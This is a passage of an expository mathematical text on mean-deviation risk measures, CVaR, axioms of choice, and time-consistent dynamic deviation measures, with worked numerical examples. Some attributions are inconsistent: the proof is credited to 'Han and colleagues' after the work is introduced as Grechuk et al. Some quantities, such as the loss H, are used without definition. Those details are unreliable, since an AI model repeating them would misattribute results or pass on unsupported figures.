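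Such ties do occur. Suppose one bet loses or wins 1 with equal probability, and a second loses 2 with probability 0.25, wins 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise breaks even. The second bet is a spread of the first, but both have mean 0 and an average upper semideviation of 0.5. The root-mean-square form separates them, since it is 0.71 for the first bet and 1 for the second.

### Axioms for mean and deviation

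Instead of choosing a formula and asking which preferences it implies, we can start from the preferences. Grechuk, Molyboha and Zabarankin (2012), in *Mean-Deviation Analysis in the Theory of Choice*, obtained coherent risk measures by relaxing the axioms of the dual theory, and mean-deviation analysis by relaxing them further. Stated for losses, their axioms for the mean-deviation case are:

- Monotonicity: a loss that is never larger is at least as good.
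- Solvability: every loss ties with some sure loss.
- Risk aversion: a mean-preserving spread is never an improvement, and a sure loss of E[X] is strictly better than an uncertain X.
- Continuity: if losses that are all at least as good as Y converge to X, then X is at least as good as Y, and likewise for "at least as bad".
- Weak convexity: if X and Y have the same mean and tie, any blend of them is at least as good as either.
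- Weak positive homogeneity: if X and Y have the same mean, multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking.
- Weak translation invariance: if X and Y have the same mean, adding the same sure loss to both doesn't change their ranking.

Preferences with these properties depend only on E[X] and D(X) for some deviation measure D. In their proof, Han and colleagues construct D from a reference loss with mean zero, such as an even chance of losing or winning 1. D(X) is the multiple of the reference loss that is ranked equally with the centred loss X − E[X]. For someone who ranks losses by CVaR at level 0.8, the reference loss has a risk of 1 and H − 1 has a risk of 4, so D(H) = 4.

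Subadditivity then follows from weak convexity. If X and Y are centred, X/D(X) and Y/D(Y) are both exactly as good as the yardstick. The weighted average (X + Y)/(D(X) + D(Y)) of the two is therefore at least as good, so its deviation is at most 1 and D(X + Y) ≤ D(X) + D(Y).

Because the translation axiom applies only to equal means, the 2012 theory allows wealth effects. For example, a person could value final wealth at the geometric mean of two numbers, expected wealth and wealth minus the CVaR of the loss at level 0.5. This valuation satisfies the axioms as long as both numbers are positive. For the bet on 500, the premium falls from 384 at a wealth of 550 to 253 at a wealth of 10,000.

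Han and colleagues require translation invariance for all pairs of losses, which removes wealth effects and leaves exactly the monotone criteria g(D) + E with a strictly increasing g. They leave open which axioms would allow a g with flat parts, such as one that ignores small deviations. If monotonicity applies only to sure losses, the same form also covers the mean plus the standard deviation and the mean plus the variance. To get R = D + E, positive homogeneity must also hold for pairs with different means, which makes g linear. The resulting preferences show constant risk aversion in Safra and Segal's sense.

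Weak positive homogeneity excludes some reasonable preferences. Let A be an even chance of losing or winning 1, and let B lose 4.9 with probability 0.02 and win 0.1 otherwise. Both have mean zero. When both are scaled to a tenth of this size, the log-exponential measure assigns B the lower risk, 0.0029 against 0.0050 for A. When both are doubled, it assigns A the lower risk, 1.3 against 5.9 for B. Someone who fears rare losses only when they are large enough to be ruinous could reasonably have preferences that reverse in this way, and no mean-deviation criterion with a homogeneous D can represent them.

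Grechuk, Molyboha and Zabarankin also discuss paradoxes that their axioms lead to and possible ways to resolve them. Schoch's *Generalised mean-risk preferences* extends their result and adds axioms for the case where the deviation measure is given in advance.

### Decisions in two stages

The defence of CVaR against the independence axiom is weak when a choice can be delayed. Suppose a coin toss selects one of two branches. Option X costs 5 in the first branch and 9 in the second. Option Y costs 0 or 6 with equal chances in the first branch, and 0 or 10 with equal chances in the second. The table gives the CVaR at level 0.5.

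| Option | Before the coin toss | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Y | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Before the toss, the worst half of Y consists of 6 and 10 in equal parts, which averages 8, compared with 9 for X, so Y is better. After the toss, X is better whichever way the coin has landed. If switching costs 0.5, the person picks Y before the toss and pays to switch to X afterwards. The total cost is 5.5 or 9.5, which is 0.5 more in every case than choosing X at the start. Expected utility rules this out, because an option's disutility before the toss is the average of its disutilities after each result, so an option that is better after either result is also better beforehand.

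One remedy is to work backwards, calculating R in each branch, treating the results as sure losses, and applying R again. Y then has a risk of 6 or 10 after the toss and 10 before it, while X still has a risk of 9, so the person chooses X from the start. But this makes risk depend on when information arrives. Suppose that H is flood damage, and that a forecast will put the chance of a flood at either 0.2 or 0, with equal probability. The CVaR at level 0.8 will be 10 or 0 after the forecast, and applying CVaR again gives 10 before it. Without the forecast, the CVaR is 5, although the distribution of the damage is the same.

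### Two rules for consistency

The equation between risk and deviation survives inside each branch. Let a subscript t mark values calculated with the information available at time t. Jia and Zhao (2023), in *On the Correspondence and the Risk Contribution for Conditional Coherent and Deviation Risk Measures*, prove that

R_t(X) = D_t(X) + E_t[X]

matches conditional coherent risk measures one-to-one with conditional deviation measures. They assume range dominance and require the reference probability to be in the risk envelope. Their deviation may be zero for an uncertain loss, because people treat some assets as riskless even though their value isn't constant. For Y the equation gives 6 = 3 + 3 in the first branch and 10 = 5 + 5 in the second.

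Linking the branches to the starting point is more difficult. For risk measures, the standard rule is the backward calculation:

R₀(X) = R₀(R_t(X))

It makes no sense for deviation measures. By the end nothing is uncertain, so the final deviation is zero, and feeding that zero back would make every earlier deviation zero too. Pistorius and Stadje (2016), in *On Dynamic Deviation Measures and Continuous-Time Portfolio Optimisation*, use the law of total variance as their model instead. The variance of Y is 18. Its mean is 3 or 5 depending on the branch, which contributes a variance of 1, and the variances within the branches are 9 and 25, which average 17. Their rule has the same form:

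D₀(X) = D₀(E_t[X]) + E[D_t(X)]

The deviation of a loss is the deviation of its updated mean plus the average deviation that will remain. Jia and Zhao begin with the rule for risk measures and substitute R = D + E on both sides, which for losses gives

D₀(X) = D₀(E_t[X] + D_t(X)) + E[D_t(X)]

The extra D_t(X) accounts for not knowing how much uncertainty will remain after the news. If the remaining deviation is the same in every branch, shift invariance removes it and the two rules agree. For Y, the remaining deviation is 3 or 5 depending on the branch, so the rules differ. With CVaR deviation at level 0.5 for each step, Pistorius and Stadje's rule gives a deviation of 1 + 4 = 5, and Jia and Zhao's gives 2 + 4 = 6. Adding the mean of 4 gives risks of 9 and 10.

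Only the figure of 10 comes from a rule that prevents reversals. With 9, Y ties with X before the toss, although X is strictly better in both branches. If the cost of 6 in the first branch were 5.8, Y would have a risk of 8.95, so the person would choose Y before the toss and again want to switch to X afterward. Someone attributing uncertainty to successive periods may still prefer the total-variance rule, because the contributions add up. For choosing between options, the rule for risk measures is safer.

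Pistorius and Stadje recognize that an investor who trades off mean against their dynamic deviation may later want to change plans. They therefore look for an equilibrium strategy, one that the investor has no reason to abandon at any moment if he will follow it afterwards. In their market model, they find one in which the amounts invested are proportional to wealth.

Law invariance leaves few measures to choose from. *Representation Results for Law Invariant Recursive Dynamic Deviation Measures and Risk Sharing* proves that a convex, law-invariant deviation measure that follows the total-variance rule in continuous time must be a positive multiple of the variance. The paper cites Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) for the corresponding result on risk measures, where law invariance and the backward rule allow only the log-exponential measure, whose scale can be chosen freely, and its two limits,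 the mean and the worst case.

The variance and the log-exponential risk measure don't match under R = D + E. The deviation that matches log-exponential risk is 4.63 for Y, but the total-variance rule would give 0.43 + 3.31 = 3.74. Variance follows the total-variance rule, but its matching risk measure, the mean plus the variance, isn't monotone and doesn't follow the backward rule.
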